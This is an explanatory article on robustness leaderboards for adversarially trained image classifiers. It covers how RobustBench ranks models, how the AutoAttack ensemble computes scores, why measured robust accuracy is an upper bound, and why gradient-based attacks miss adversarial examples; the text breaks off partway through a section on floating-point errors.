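# Overestimated robustness on public leaderboards: how the scores and ranks of adversarially trained image classifiers change under stronger attacks

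## What a robustness leaderboard measures

Image classifiers, now almost always neural networks, assign a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". High accuracy on ordinary photographs does not carry over to photographs altered to fool the network. RobustBench, the main public leaderboard and model collection for robust image classifiers, lists one conventionally trained network for comparison. That network labels 94.78% of the test images correctly, but 0.0% once an attacker may shift each pixel value by up to about 3% of its range.

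Researchers have responded by training networks to withstand such changes, and public leaderboards rank these networks by the share of test images they still classify correctly under attack. This share depends on both the network and the attack. A better attack may cause errors on images that the network classified correctly under an earlier one, so a network's lowest recorded score can only stay the same or fall. The reliability of a leaderboard rank depends on how far scores fall under stronger attacks and whether the order of the networks changes.

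### Adversarial examples and how attackers look for them

A classifier *f* takes an image *x* and returns one raw score for each class, called a logit. The class with the largest logit is the prediction. For an image whose true class is *y*, the margin is the true class's logit minus the largest other logit:

$$m(x,y) = f(x)_y - \max_{c \neq y} f(x)_c$$

If a picture of a cat gets a logit of 4.1 for "cat", 3.6 for "dog" and less for every other class, its margin is 0.5 and the prediction is correct. An attack succeeds when it makes the margin negative.

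An adversarial example is an input changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that the classifier gets it wrong. The limit is the threat model, meaning the set Δ of changes an attacker may make. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, the paper behind the leaderboard, count a change δ as successful if it belongs to Δ and the largest logit for *x* + δ belongs to some class other than *y*. The threat models that matter most here bound the size of the change:

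$$\Delta = \{\delta : \|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon\}$$

The number ε is the maximum perturbation size, and *p* selects the norm used to measure it. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the size of a perturbation is the largest change to any single pixel value. Setting ε = 8/255 therefore lets the attacker change every pixel value by up to 8 of the 255 steps between darkest and brightest. Researchers choose ε small enough that a person would still give the altered image its original label. With a much larger ε, the attacker could make the image show a different object, and a changed prediction would not be an error.

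Attacks also differ in the information they use. A white-box attack uses the network's internals, especially its gradients, which show how the output would respond to a small change in each pixel value. A black-box attack uses only the network's outputs for the images it is given. RobustBench assumes an attacker with full knowledge of the model, who can also use black-box methods. These can help when the gradients are uninformative.

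The standard white-box method is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It needs a loss *L*, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. Starting at the original image or at a random point close to it, PGD repeats one update:

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\Big(x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x_t), y)\big)\Big)$$

Each step moves every pixel value by the step size α in whichever direction raises the loss. The projection Π then moves any value more than ε from the original back to the edge of the allowed range, and keeps the result a valid image. Evaluators choose how many steps to run, within the limits of their available compute. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) tracks one network's accuracy with a 20-step version, while *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports accuracy after 100 steps.

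The same procedure supplies the main defence. Adversarial training means training a model on adversarial examples made against it during training, and its goal takes the form of a minimum over a maximum:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in \Delta} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta), y\big)\Big]$$

θ stands for the network's weights and 𝔼 for the average over the training data. The inner maximum finds the most damaging change to each image for the current network, and the outer minimum adjusts the weights so that even this change does little harm. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so practitioners run a few PGD steps and train on the resulting images. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* uses ten steps for each of three common training methods. Croce and colleagues observed that the best entries on their ℓ∞ and ℓ2 boards were still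 variants of this method, improved with extra data, early stopping and weight averaging. Training has since grown much larger in scale, and the present leader on CIFAR-10 was trained with 300 million additional synthetic images.

### Why every measured score is an upper bound

The true robust accuracy of a classifier is the share of test images that it labels correctly under every change the threat model allows. There are far too many changes to try them all. Each image in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers. If each number may move by up to eight whole steps in either direction, one image has about 17^3072 altered versions, a number with 3,780 digits. Exact methods that avoid brute force do not scale to large networks. Croce and colleagues note that for ℓp threat models the problem is NP-hard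 even for single-layer networks, which means that no known method solves every case in reasonable time.

The robust accuracy reported on leaderboards is the share of test images that a classifier still labels correctly after evaluators run an attack on them. Images that the classifier gets wrong without an attack also count as failures.

An adversarial example proves that an image is vulnerable, so no robust image is counted as vulnerable. But an image is counted as robust whenever the attack fails, even though the attack may have missed an adversarial example by stopping too soon or starting in a poor place. The measured share of robust images is therefore always at least as large as the true share.

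For example, suppose a classifier is tested on ten images with two attacks, and it classifies nine of the images correctly when there is no attack. Attack A makes it misclassify images 1, 2 and 3. Attack B is weaker and makes it misclassify only images 3 and 4.

| Image | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | 90% |
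| Attack A | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | 60% |
| Attack B | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | 70% |
| A and B together | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | 50% |

Attack B is useful even though it gives a higher score than attack A (70% against 60%), because it breaks image 4, which A missed. An attack ensemble runs several attacks on each image and counts the image as robust only if all of them fail. Combining A and B this way gives a score of 50%. Adding an attack to an ensemble can lower the score but cannot raise it. The 50% is still only an upper bound, because if image 5 has an adversarial example that neither attack found, the true value is 40% or less.

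The average over the two attacks, 65%, doesn't describe any real adversary, because an attacker would use whichever attack works. Croce and colleagues note that DEEPSEC, an earlier benchmark, drew criticism for reporting such averages.

A worked example in the leaderboard's own documentation, which Ecosyste.ms' *robustbench* reproduces, follows the same course with a real network. Of 50 CIFAR-10 images the network gets 46 right without an attack. Plain PGD leaves 29 of them standing, or 58%. A PGD variant that adjusts its own step size leaves 27, and the same variant with a different loss function breaks one more, which brings the score to 52%. The network, the images and ε are the same at each stage. (Fifty images say little about the network's overall level: on the full test set its score under the complete standard attack is 59.53%.)

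Certification methods produce a lower bound on robust accuracy by proving, for particular images, that no allowed change can alter the prediction. One RobustBench entry, a small five-layer network, has both a lower and an upper bound. It is proven robust on 32.24% of the test images and scores 32.64% under attack, so the true value lies somewhere in a gap of 0.4 percentage points, but the network classifies only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly. Croce and colleagues leave lower bounds out of the benchmark, arguing that they often fall far short of the true value, especially for networks whose training did not aim at certification. The models at the top of the leaderboard have an upper bound but no published lower bound.

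Ranks can be wrong as well as scores, because a leaderboard sorts models by upper bounds on their robust accuracy, and the order of these bounds can differ from the order of the true values. Suppose model P scores 70% and model Q scores 69%, but the attack missed vulnerable images worth 3 points on P and 1 point on Q. Q is then more robust, with a true robust accuracy of 68% against P's 67%. The ranking is reliable when the attack misses about the same percentage of images on every model, or when the gap between two models' scores is larger than any plausible difference in what the attack missed.

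### What RobustBench tests and what it admits

Public contests in this field are older than RobustBench. Aleksander Madry's laboratory, whose 2018 paper made PGD-based adversarial training the usual approach, kept a list of the strongest attacks on its own CIFAR-10 network. By the time Croce and colleagues wrote, the top two attacks on that list differed by only 0.03 points. Croce and colleagues suspected that some attacks had become overfitted to the one or two networks everybody used. Two competitions at the NeurIPS machine learning conference, in 2017 and 2018, looked for robust models but closed at a fixed deadline.

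RobustBench turned the Madry arrangement around by running one standard attack on many models and leaving entry open. The standard attack is AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, three of them white-box and one black-box. Its two most prominent tracks use the ℓ∞ norm:

- On CIFAR-10 the attack runs on all 10,000 test images with ε = 8/255.
- ImageNet, with photographs in a thousand classes, has a validation set of 50,000 images, which is too many for an expensive attack. Croce and colleagues drew 5,000 at random and fixed them for all models, with ε = 4/255.

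One image changes the score by 0.01 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 0.02 on ImageNet. The leaderboard also has tracks for CIFAR-100 (a hundred classes), for the ℓ2 norm and for natural corruptions such as fog.

Test conditions vary slightly within a track. Seven of the CIFAR-10 entries on RobustBench are marked as using ε = 0.031, about 7.9/255, instead of 8/255. On ImageNet, models are allowed to resize and crop the images differently, so attackers can alter more pixels on some models than on others. Croce and colleagues treat the resizing and cropping as a design choice, like the architecture.

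Three entry rules are meant to exclude defences that hamper the attack without removing the adversarial examples. First, the network's gradients with respect to the image must in general be non-zero. A network that rounds its inputs to a few coarse levels, for instance, has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so PGD has no direction to follow. Second, the computation must be deterministic. Random elements make the gradient noisy, and they change the definition of robust accuracy because the prediction for one image can vary from run to run. Third, the network may not solve an optimisation problem each time it classifies an image, because obtaining gradients through such a loop is very difficult or takes an enormous amount of computation.

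Croce and colleagues concede that these rules could bias research against whole families of defences. They preferred a reliable score for a narrower set of models, and they promise to lift the restrictions if somebody finds a reliable standard test for the excluded models. This choice seems reasonable for a ranking, although the rules cannot guarantee that AutoAttack works well on every model they allow.

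Submitters must also have a public paper describing the method and share the trained weights, privately if they wish. The maintainers then run the evaluation themselves. They may temporarily list a model without its weights, marked as unverified, but reserve the right to remove it.

Many of the submitted networks are also publicly available in a collection called the Model Zoo, and users can load a trained model in two lines of code. This may be the most useful part of the project for studying overestimated scores, because anyone with a new attack can try it on dozens of ranked models and compare the results with the published scores.

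### Three columns, and the one that sets the order

Each row on the leaderboard gives a model's accuracy on unaltered images, its architecture, where it was published and whether it was trained with extra data. Three more columns concern how reliable the score is.

"AutoAttack robust accuracy" is the result of the standard evaluation. "Best known robust accuracy" is the lowest score that any accepted evaluation, including AutoAttack, has found for the model. Outsiders can submit an evaluation through a form on the project's code page. The maintainers say in RobustBench's website repository that they regard AutoAttack and adaptive attacks, which are designed for one particular defence, as complementary. Even a tiny reduction counts. On RobustBench's CIFAR-100 track, an outside attack called MALT lowered the leading model's score from 42.67% to 42.66%, a difference of one image in ten thousand.

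The "AA eval. potentially unreliable" column shows whether AutoAttack issued a warning, which it does when its black-box component lowers the score by more than 0.2 points beyond what the white-box attacks achieved. An attack that can use the gradients should normally do better than one that cannot, so a black-box attack that succeeds where the white-box attacks failed is a sign that the gradients are misleading. Croce and colleagues derived the rule from a single model, for which the black-box step alone lowered the score by more than 10 points. With 30 restarts instead of one, the score dropped further, from 18.50% to 7.40%. About a third of the CIFAR-10 entries, mostly older ones, have "Unknown" in this column, so the absence of a warning doesn't show that their evaluations are reliable.

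RobustBench ranks models by their best known accuracy. The clearest example is MeanSparse, a method that adds an operation to an already trained network. Its largest CIFAR-10 model has the highest accuracy under AutoAttack, 75.28%, but ranks second because an attack adapted to the added operation lowered its accuracy to 73.10%. The first-place model has 73.71% in both columns.

People who copy numbers from the site do not always follow this order. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a study of how much ordinary accuracy robust models lose, ranks models by the AutoAttack column and so names MeanSparse as the most robust on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The difference is even larger on ImageNet, where MeanSparse scores 62.12% under AutoAttack but has a best known value of 58.92%, which puts it third.

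In the CIFAR-10 track, the two accuracy columns differ for 16 of the 98 robust models. Eleven of these differences come from submitters who added the MultiTargeted attack to their own evaluation, and range from 0.01 to 0.13 points. The other five range from 0.37 to 11.10 points. The columns agree for the remaining 82 models, either because other attackers tried and could not do better than AutoAttack or because nobody submitted an attempt. The table does not show which, so readers cannot tell from it how thoroughly a "best known" value has been tested.

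### The present standings

The table below lists the top five models on each ℓ∞ track. The CIFAR-10 figures are from RobustBench as of April 2026, and the ImageNet figures are from the copy of RobustBench's documentation on Ecosyste.ms. Names and years follow the leaderboard's model collection, and "robust" is the best known robust accuracy.

| Rank | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | Clean | Robust | ImageNet, ε = 4/255 | Clean | Robust |
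|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bartoldson 2024, WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% | Xu 2024, MIMIR Swin-L | 78.62% | 59.68% |
| 2 | Amini 2024, MeanSparse WideResNet-94-16 | 93.60% | 73.10% | Liu 2023, Swin-L | 78.92% | 59.56% |
| 3 | Bartoldson 2024, WideResNet-82-8 | 93.11% | 71.59% | Amini 2024, MeanSparse Swin-L | 78.80% | 58.92% |
| 4 | Peng 2023, RaWideResNet-70-16 | 93.27% | 71.07% | Bai 2024, MixedNUTS | 81.48% | 58.50% |
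| 5 | Wang 2023, WideResNet-70-16 | 93.25% | 70.69% | Liu 2023, ConvNeXt-L | 78.02% | 58.48% |

The ten entries are not fully independent. The second model on CIFAR-10 adds the MeanSparse operation to the first, and MixedNUTS combines a robust network with a more accurate ordinary one.

Some models on the leaderboards are separated by only a few test images. The top two ImageNet models differ by 0.12 percentage points, or six images out of 5,000, and fourth and fifth place differ by one image. On CIFAR-10, the leader is 61 images ahead of second place and 212 ahead of third. An attack that finds a handful of new adversarial examples on one model and none on the next could therefore reorder the top of the ImageNet list, but it would need to find many more to displace the CIFAR-10 leader.

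The leaderboard has grown, but it has had little recent activity. When Croce and colleagues described it, the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet ℓ∞ tracks had 63 and 6 models, and the best CIFAR-10 model reached 66.56% robust accuracy. That model now ranks eleventh. By July 2026, Bunzel counted 98 and 30 models, the newest from 2024. RobustBench does not publish when it added each model, but the latest dated paper on the ImageNet list is a preprint from September 2024, and the CIFAR-10 count was the same in July 2026 as in April.

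Researchers still take models from RobustBench. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, from November 2026, compares robust networks with human judgement and loads two of its four main networks through RobustBench. It adds 17 more by taking the 24 highest-ranked ImageNet models and dropping seven that were not independent of the main four. The paper says these models were ranked by AutoAttack accuracy.

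## How AutoAttack produces the score

Before 2020, researchers who proposed a defence usually also chose the attack that tested it. They had to set PGD's step size, number of steps and loss function, and a poor choice made their defence look stronger. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) noted that even papers that tried to follow published guidelines for evaluating defences could make mistakes. They introduced AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that need no tuning because their settings stay the same for every model and dataset.

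AutoAttack first runs the model on the unaltered images and removes those the model misclassifies. It then runs four attacks in sequence on the rest. Each attack starts from the original versions of the remaining images, and AutoAttack removes every image for which the attack finds an adversarial example. The leaderboard score is the share of all the images that remain after the fourth attack.

| Order | Attack | Information used | Runs per image | Length of each run |
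|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | APGD with cross-entropy loss | gradients | 1 | 100 steps |
| 2 | APGD with targeted DLR loss | gradients | 9, one per target class | 100 steps |
| 3 | Targeted FAB | gradients | 9, one per target class | 100 steps |
| 4 | Square | output scores only | 1 | up to 5,000 queries |

A query is one pass of an image through the network. (The introduction to Croce and Hein's paper mentions five restarts for each white-box attack, but the detailed settings later in the paper, which the table follows, do not include them.)

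### APGD: a PGD that sets its own step size

Ordinary PGD uses a fixed step size. Croce and Hein found that its loss levels off after a few steps, so running it longer achieves little, and that the best step size differs between models. Their version, Auto-PGD (APGD), starts with large steps to explore the allowed set and shortens them when progress slows.

The first step size is 2ε, which is enough to carry a pixel value from one end of its allowed range to the other. Each update has two parts:

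$$z_{k+1} = \Pi_\varepsilon\big(x_k + \eta_k\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_k))\big)$$

$$x_{k+1} = \Pi_\varepsilon\big(x_k + 0.75\,(z_{k+1} - x_k) + 0.25\,(x_k - x_{k-1})\big)$$

The first line is a normal PGD step of size η. The second takes three quarters of that step and adds a quarter of the previous movement. This added term, called momentum, keeps the search from changing direction too abruptly while the steps are large.

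APGD reviews the step size at fixed checkpoints. In a run of 100 steps these fall at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99, so the reviews become more frequent as the run goes on. APGD halves the step size if either of two conditions holds:

- fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss;
- the step size did not change at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss found so far has not improved since then.

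After halving the step size, APGD returns to the point with the highest loss so far. Suppose that on CIFAR-10, where the first step size is 16/255, 15 of the first 22 steps (68%) raise the loss. APGD then cuts the step size to 8/255 and resumes from the best point. If 17 steps (77%) had raised the loss, it would have continued from its current point with the same step size.

Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of ordinary PGD, using three step sizes with and without momentum, on 43 models trained for ℓ∞ robustness. With the cross-entropy loss, APGD did better than the best of the six on 32 models. The average gain was modest, with models still classifying 54.00% of images correctly under APGD and 54.84% under the strongest single version of PGD. APGD was less effective mainly on models with gradient masking, where gradients help an attack little and very large steps work better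 because they amount to a random search.

In AutoAttack's first stage, APGD maximises the cross-entropy loss, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives to the true class. This attack is untargeted, so it succeeds if the model predicts any wrong class.

### Targeted APGD and the DLR loss

Cross-entropy depends on the scale of the logits, and its gradient can vanish when they are very large. For the second stage, Croce and Hein therefore designed a loss that ignores scale, the difference of logits ratio, or DLR. If *z* denotes the logits and π₁, π₂, π₃ and so on list the classes from the largest logit to the smallest, then

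$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y) = -\,\frac{m(x,y)}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}}$$

The numerator *m* is the margin, and the denominator is the gap between the largest and the third-largest logit. The loss is between −1 and 0 when the model classifies the image correctly and positive when the model misclassifies it.

A model might give a picture of a cat logits of 4.1 for "cat", 3.6 for "dog", 2.1 for "deer", 1.1 for "frog", and less for the other classes. The margin is 0.5 and the denominator is 2.0, so the DLR loss is −0.25. Multiplying all the logits by ten would not change the model's predictions. The margin would grow to 5 and the denominator to 20, so the loss would still be −0.25.

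AutoAttack uses a targeted form, which pushes the image towards one chosen wrong class *t*:

$$\text{Targeted-DLR}(x,y,t) = -\,\frac{z_y - z_t}{z_{\pi_1} - \tfrac{1}{2}(z_{\pi_3} + z_{\pi_4})}$$

For the cat picture with "dog" as the target, this gives −0.5/2.5 = −0.2. The new denominator uses the average of the third and fourth logits because the original one fails when the target is the class in third place. With "deer" as the target, the numerator and the original denominator would both be 4.1 − 2.1, so the loss would stay at −1 however the logits moved.

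The attack runs once for each of nine target classes, the wrong classes with the highest logits on the unaltered image. CIFAR-10 has only nine wrong classes, so the attack targets all of them. On ImageNet it targets nine of 999, and only the untargeted attacks can reach the other 990.

Croce and Hein found that nine runs aimed at particular classes gave a lower score than five untargeted runs with the DLR loss on 35 of 36 models for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The largest difference was on a model that scored 48.41% under the untargeted attack and 35.93% under the targeted one.

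### Targeted FAB: the smallest successful change

APGD searches within ε of the original image for changes that raise the loss. The third attack, Fast Adaptive Boundary (FAB), searches for the smallest change that alters the prediction, without limiting the search to ε. The image fails if that change is no larger than ε.

To decide where to go, FAB treats the network as if it were linear near the current point. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the estimated distance to the boundary between the true class and target *t* is then

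$$d_t \approx \frac{|z_y - z_t|}{\|\nabla_x (z_y - z_t)\|_1}$$

that is, the difference between the two logits divided by how fast it can change. Melis, Scionis and colleagues, in *Less is More*, a 2025 study of AutoAttack's components, describe the procedure. FAB starts at the original image or at a random point no more than ε/2 away. It projects the current point onto the estimated boundary and blends the result with a projection from the original image, so that the search does not wander off. Once it has crossed into the wrong class it moves part of the way back towards the original, and it keeps the closest adversarial example it has found.

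The original, untargeted FAB compares all the wrong classes at every step and computes a gradient for each, which takes too much computation with ImageNet's thousand classes. The targeted version uses one wrong class per run, and AutoAttack runs it on the same nine targets as before.

### Square: random search without gradients

AutoAttack runs Square on the images that all three white-box attacks failed to make the model misclassify. Square uses only the model's output scores, so misleading gradients cannot affect it.

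The attack tries a random change to a square patch of the image, within the limit ε, and checks the model's output. If the change improves the loss, Square keeps it and builds on it. Otherwise, Square discards it. The squares begin large and shrink on a fixed schedule. *Square Attack*, the paper that introduced the method, distinguishes this iterative search from drawing random points in the allowed set, which would make no use of earlier successes.

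### What each attack contributes

In *Efficient Robustness Evaluation via Constraint Relaxation* (2025), Pan, Wu and colleagues ran the four attacks separately on a CIFAR-10 model by Cui and colleagues, a WideResNet-28-10. The last column gives the average number of forward passes per image.

| Attack | Robust accuracy | Forward passes |
|---|---|---|
| APGD with cross-entropy, alone | 70.36% | 378 |
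| Targeted APGD with DLR, alone | 67.78% | 649 |
| Targeted FAB, alone | 68.26% | 1,299 |
| Square, alone | 74.05% | 3,873 |
| AutoAttack | 67.73% | 5,344 |

Targeted APGD alone gives nearly the same score as the whole ensemble. Adding the other three attacks lowers the score by 0.05 points, or five images out of 10,000, and by four images on a second WideResNet-28-10. The cross-entropy attack probably had an advantage here. It used 378 passes per image, far more than a single run of 100 steps needs, which suggests that Pan and colleagues gave it five restarts.

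Melis and colleagues ran the attacks in sequence on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and recorded the share broken after each stage. They tested three ordinary robust networks and a sparse ResNet-18 whose defence works by making gradients uninformative.

| Broken after | WideResNet-28-10 | PreActResNet-18 | XCiT-L12 | Sparse ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APGD with cross-entropy | 28.6% | 38.8% | 40.0% | 65.6% |
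| + targeted APGD | 32.2% | 41.4% | 41.9% | 76.7% |
| + targeted FAB | 32.2% | 41.4% | 42.0% | 76.7% |
| + Square | 32.2% | 41.4% | 42.0% | 86.3% |

On the three ordinary models, FAB and Square together broke at most one more image, although they used 78% of the queries on the WideResNet. Melis and colleagues conclude that the extra queries are not worthwhile for models that do not obfuscate their gradients. But an evaluator may not know in advance which models those are. On the sparse ResNet-18, leaving out Square would have raised the score from 13.7% to 23.3%.

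The older defences in Croce and Hein's tests provide stronger evidence for using different kinds of attack. On one defence, accuracy was 89.48% under APGD with cross-entropy but zero under the targeted version. On another, FAB left accuracy unchanged at 79.28%, while Square reduced it to 20.44%. Square was also the strongest attack, or tied for strongest, on all nine models for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Croce and Hein also calculated the largest gap between each attack and the best attack on the same model. This gap was under 12 percentage points for targeted APGD, but 59 for FAB, 70 for Square and 89 for APGD with cross-entropy.

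### The 2020 re-evaluation of published defences

Croce and Hein tried AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers, most of them from leading conferences. It gave a lower score than the original paper for 48 of the 49 deterministic models, by more than 10 points for 13 of them and more than 30 points for eight. In the worst case, an MNIST model's score fell from a reported 64.25% to zero. The exception was a model with a reported score of 52.81%, which AutoAttack scored at 52.84%. Its developers had tested it with 180 restarts of 200 steps each, which takes far more computation than AutoAttack.

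Randomised defences needed a modified AutoAttack, which averages 20 gradients at each step of APGD and leaves out FAB. This version lowered all nine reported scores, seven of them by more than 10 points.

The 25 CIFAR-10 models that Croce and Hein tested at ε = 8/255 fall into two groups. Sixteen lost less than 6 points, typically between 2 and 5, and nine lost more than 11. The choice of images may explain part of the smaller drops, since some of the original papers had tested only a subset.

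The second group included most of the apparent leaders. The table lists the five of these 25 models with the highest reported scores, along with Madry and colleagues' original model, trained against PGD attacks.

| Defence | Reported | AutoAttack | Place as reported | Place under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial interpolation training | 68.7% | 36.45% | 1 | 17 |
| Bilateral adversarial training, first model | 66.9% | 26.93% | 2 | 22 |
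| Adversarial training with extra unlabelled data | 62.5% | 59.53% | 3 | 1 |
| Feature scattering | 60.6% | 36.64% | 4 | 16 |
| Bilateral adversarial training, second model | 58.6% | 29.35% | 5 | 21 |
| PGD adversarial training (Madry) | 47.04% | 44.04% | 17 | 10 |

Four of the five were less robust than Madry's model, which they had been reported to beat by 11 to 22 points. Anyone choosing a method to build on from the published numbers would probably have picked one of these four. The sample may even make the field look better than it is, because several research groups did not reply to Croce and Hein's requests for models or could not supply one.

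This record is the main reason the leaderboard uses AutoAttack. When introducing RobustBench, Croce and colleagues say that AutoAttack consistently improves on published evaluations, combines white-box and black-box attacks and has no settings to tune. They also say they will replace it if another attack without tuning is consistently stronger on a wide range of models and needs similar computation. Croce and Hein had described AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, not as the ultimate attack.

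### Warnings that a score may be too high

The leaderboard's "potentially unreliable" column is based on a warning that appears when Square lowers the score by more than 0.2 points (20 images on CIFAR-10, 10 on the ImageNet track). In tests by Melis and colleagues, Square lowered the score by 9.6 points on the sparse ResNet-18 and not at all on the three ordinary models, so this threshold easily separates the two cases.

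Other checks concern models for which the standard version is unsuitable. The developers added a set of automatic checks in September 2021, according to the copy of AutoAttack's documentation on Ecosyste.ms. Before the attacks begin, the software runs a first batch of images through the model and looks for three problems:

- The outputs change when the same images go through again, which points to a randomised defence.
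- The outputs look like probabilities instead of logits. Converting logits to probabilities can flatten the gradients, and the DLR loss needs the raw values.
- The model computes gradients while it classifies, a sign that it is running an optimisation of its own.

The second problem is usually a mistake by the user. The other two correspond to RobustBench's entry rules.

A warning does not change the score, and somebody still has to design a better attack and run it. The 0.2-point rule only compares AutoAttack's four components with one another, so an adversarial example that all four have missed cannot trigger it.

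### What a full evaluation costs

Pan and colleagues put the time needed to evaluate the top two CIFAR-10 models at 114.6 and 177.0 hours on a single NVIDIA V100, a data-centre graphics processor released in 2017. This is about 41 and 64 seconds per image. Smaller networks take much less time. Croce and colleagues needed 11.8 hours for a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 and 1.6 hours for a ResNet-18 on ImageNet.

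AutoAttack takes more computation on robust models because it stops attacking an image as soon as one attack succeeds. An image that survives goes through all 19 white-box runs and then all 5,000 of Square's queries. On the model by Cui and colleagues, 67.73% of the images survive, so Square's queries on them average about 3,390 forward passes per test image, nearly two thirds of the total.

Repeating the evaluation changes the result very little. Croce and colleagues ran it with four random seeds on each of four models and found standard deviations of at most 0.018 points. But a stable score can still overstate robustness, because AutoAttack can miss the same adversarial examples in every run. Pan and colleagues took 18 images on which their own, newer attack had succeeded and AutoAttack had failed, and ran AutoAttack on them with 100 different seeds. It failed on ten of the images every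 time and succeeded on each of the other eight in 5% to 47% of the runs.

Software versions can change the score more than the random seed does. On ImageNet, Croce and colleagues saw a model's accuracy on unaltered images differ by up to 0.16 points between versions of the PyTorch libraries, probably because the versions resize images slightly differently. So they fixed the versions, though they expected these differences not to affect the ranking. The top two ImageNet models are now only 0.12 points apart, so reproducing their order requires the same versions.

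### Reduced versions and their scores

Many researchers do not have a hundred GPU hours to test one model, so they shorten the test. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) uses a fixed quarter of the CIFAR test images, takes 40 steps per run instead of 100, and omits FAB. The last two changes follow the settings used by the team behind the current CIFAR-10 leader. Wang reports that the resulting scores are about 0.5 points higher than the leaderboard's and attributes the difference to some borderline images that survive the shorter attack.

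The difference between Wang's scores and the leaderboard's varies by model. The CIFAR-10 leader scores 74.1% in Wang's test against 73.71% on the leaderboard, and the fifth-placed model 71.3% against 70.69%, while the model by Cui and colleagues scores 67.7% in both. Some models score lower in Wang's test, including a CIFAR-100 model with 38.6% against 39.18% and the ImageNet leader with 58.3% against 59.68%. A weaker attack cannot produce a lower score on the same images, so the choice of images is the likely cause.

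Using fewer steps or fewer attacks can only raise a score, apart from random variation, while testing on fewer images can raise or lower it by more than half a point. For a model with 70% robust accuracy, the score on 2,500 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 images has a standard error of about 0.8 points relative to the full set. Leaving out FAB probably matters least of Wang's three cuts, because FAB added little in the tests by Melis and colleagues.

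*Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) runs all four attacks on only 1,024 validation images. Because the sample is small, the standard error is about 1.6 percentage points when robust accuracy is near 50%. That is acceptable for studying whether non-robust models leak more of their training data, but too large to distinguish models with adjacent ranks on a leaderboard.

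Comparisons within one paper are safer, provided that every model is tested on the same images with the same attack. Wang fits a new final layer to the CIFAR-10 leader and reports a rise from 74.1% to 76.4%, a gain of 2.3 points. Against the original model's leaderboard score of 73.71%, the gain would look like 2.7 points, and the modified model would rank first. Even the 2.3-point gain needs some caution, because the two scores do not come from quite the same attack. The new layer obscures the gradients, so Wang attacked the modified model partly through substitute networks with usable gradients.

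## Why an attack misses adversarial examples that exist

PGD, APGD and FAB use gradients at the current image to choose the direction of each step. They miss an adversarial example when the gradient points in the wrong direction, or when following a correct gradient leads to a point where the attack can make no further progress. Both failures can happen even when the network isn't robust. Some changes to a network shift its PGD score by several points without changing any of its predictions.

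### Confident predictions and rounding error

The cross-entropy loss is −log *p_y*, and the network computes the probability of each class *i* from the logits as $p_i = e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image has two terms:

$$\nabla_x L = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y \;+\; \sum_{c \neq y} p_c\,\nabla_x z_c$$

The first term of the cross-entropy gradient lowers the true class's logit, with weight 1 − *p_y*, where *p_y* is the true class's probability. The second raises each wrong class's logit in proportion to that class's probability. When the network is confident in the true class, all these weights are close to zero, so the gradient is tiny. In exact arithmetic, its size would not matter to PGD under the ℓ∞ norm, which uses only the sign of each component.

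However, computers store numbers with limited precision. With two classes, a margin of 20 and 32-bit floating-point numbers, the wrong class has probability 2.06 × 10⁻⁹, which the format can store. The true class should have probability 1 − 2.06 × 10⁻⁹, but the nearest 32-bit number below 1 is about 1 − 6 × 10⁻⁸, so the computer rounds the probability to exactly 1. Then 1 − *p_y* is zero and the first term disappears.

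The surviving term can have the opposite sign from the correct gradient. Suppose that brightening one pixel by a unit raises the true class's logit by 3 and the wrong class's logit by 1. The correct gradient for that pixel is 2.06 × 10⁻⁹ × (1 − 3), which is negative, so PGD should darken it. Without the true class's term, the gradient is 2.06 × 10⁻⁹ × 1, which is positive, so PGD brightens the pixel and increases the true class's margin over the wrong class.

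At still larger margins, the second term also becomes zero. Yu and Xu (2023), in *Efficient Loss Function by Minimizing the Detrimental Effect of Floating-point Errors*, put the threshold at a margin of about 16.6 in 16-bit arithmetic, 103 in 32-bit and 744 in 64-bit. Above it, the whole gradient is zero, so PGD stays where it started and the measured robust accuracy equals the accuracy on unaltered images. One network on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, trained with neural level sets, has margins in the thousands. It classifies 81.30% of unaltered images correctly and 79.12% after 100 steps of PGD with cross-entropy, but its AutoAttack score on RobustBench is 40.22%.

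Yu and Xu's remedy is a loss they call MIFPE, for "minimise the impact of floating-point errors". It rescales the logits before computing cross-entropy:

$$L_{\text{MIFPE}}(z,y) = L_{\text{CE}}\!\left(\frac{T}{\Delta}\,z,\; y\right), \qquad \Delta = z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_2}$$

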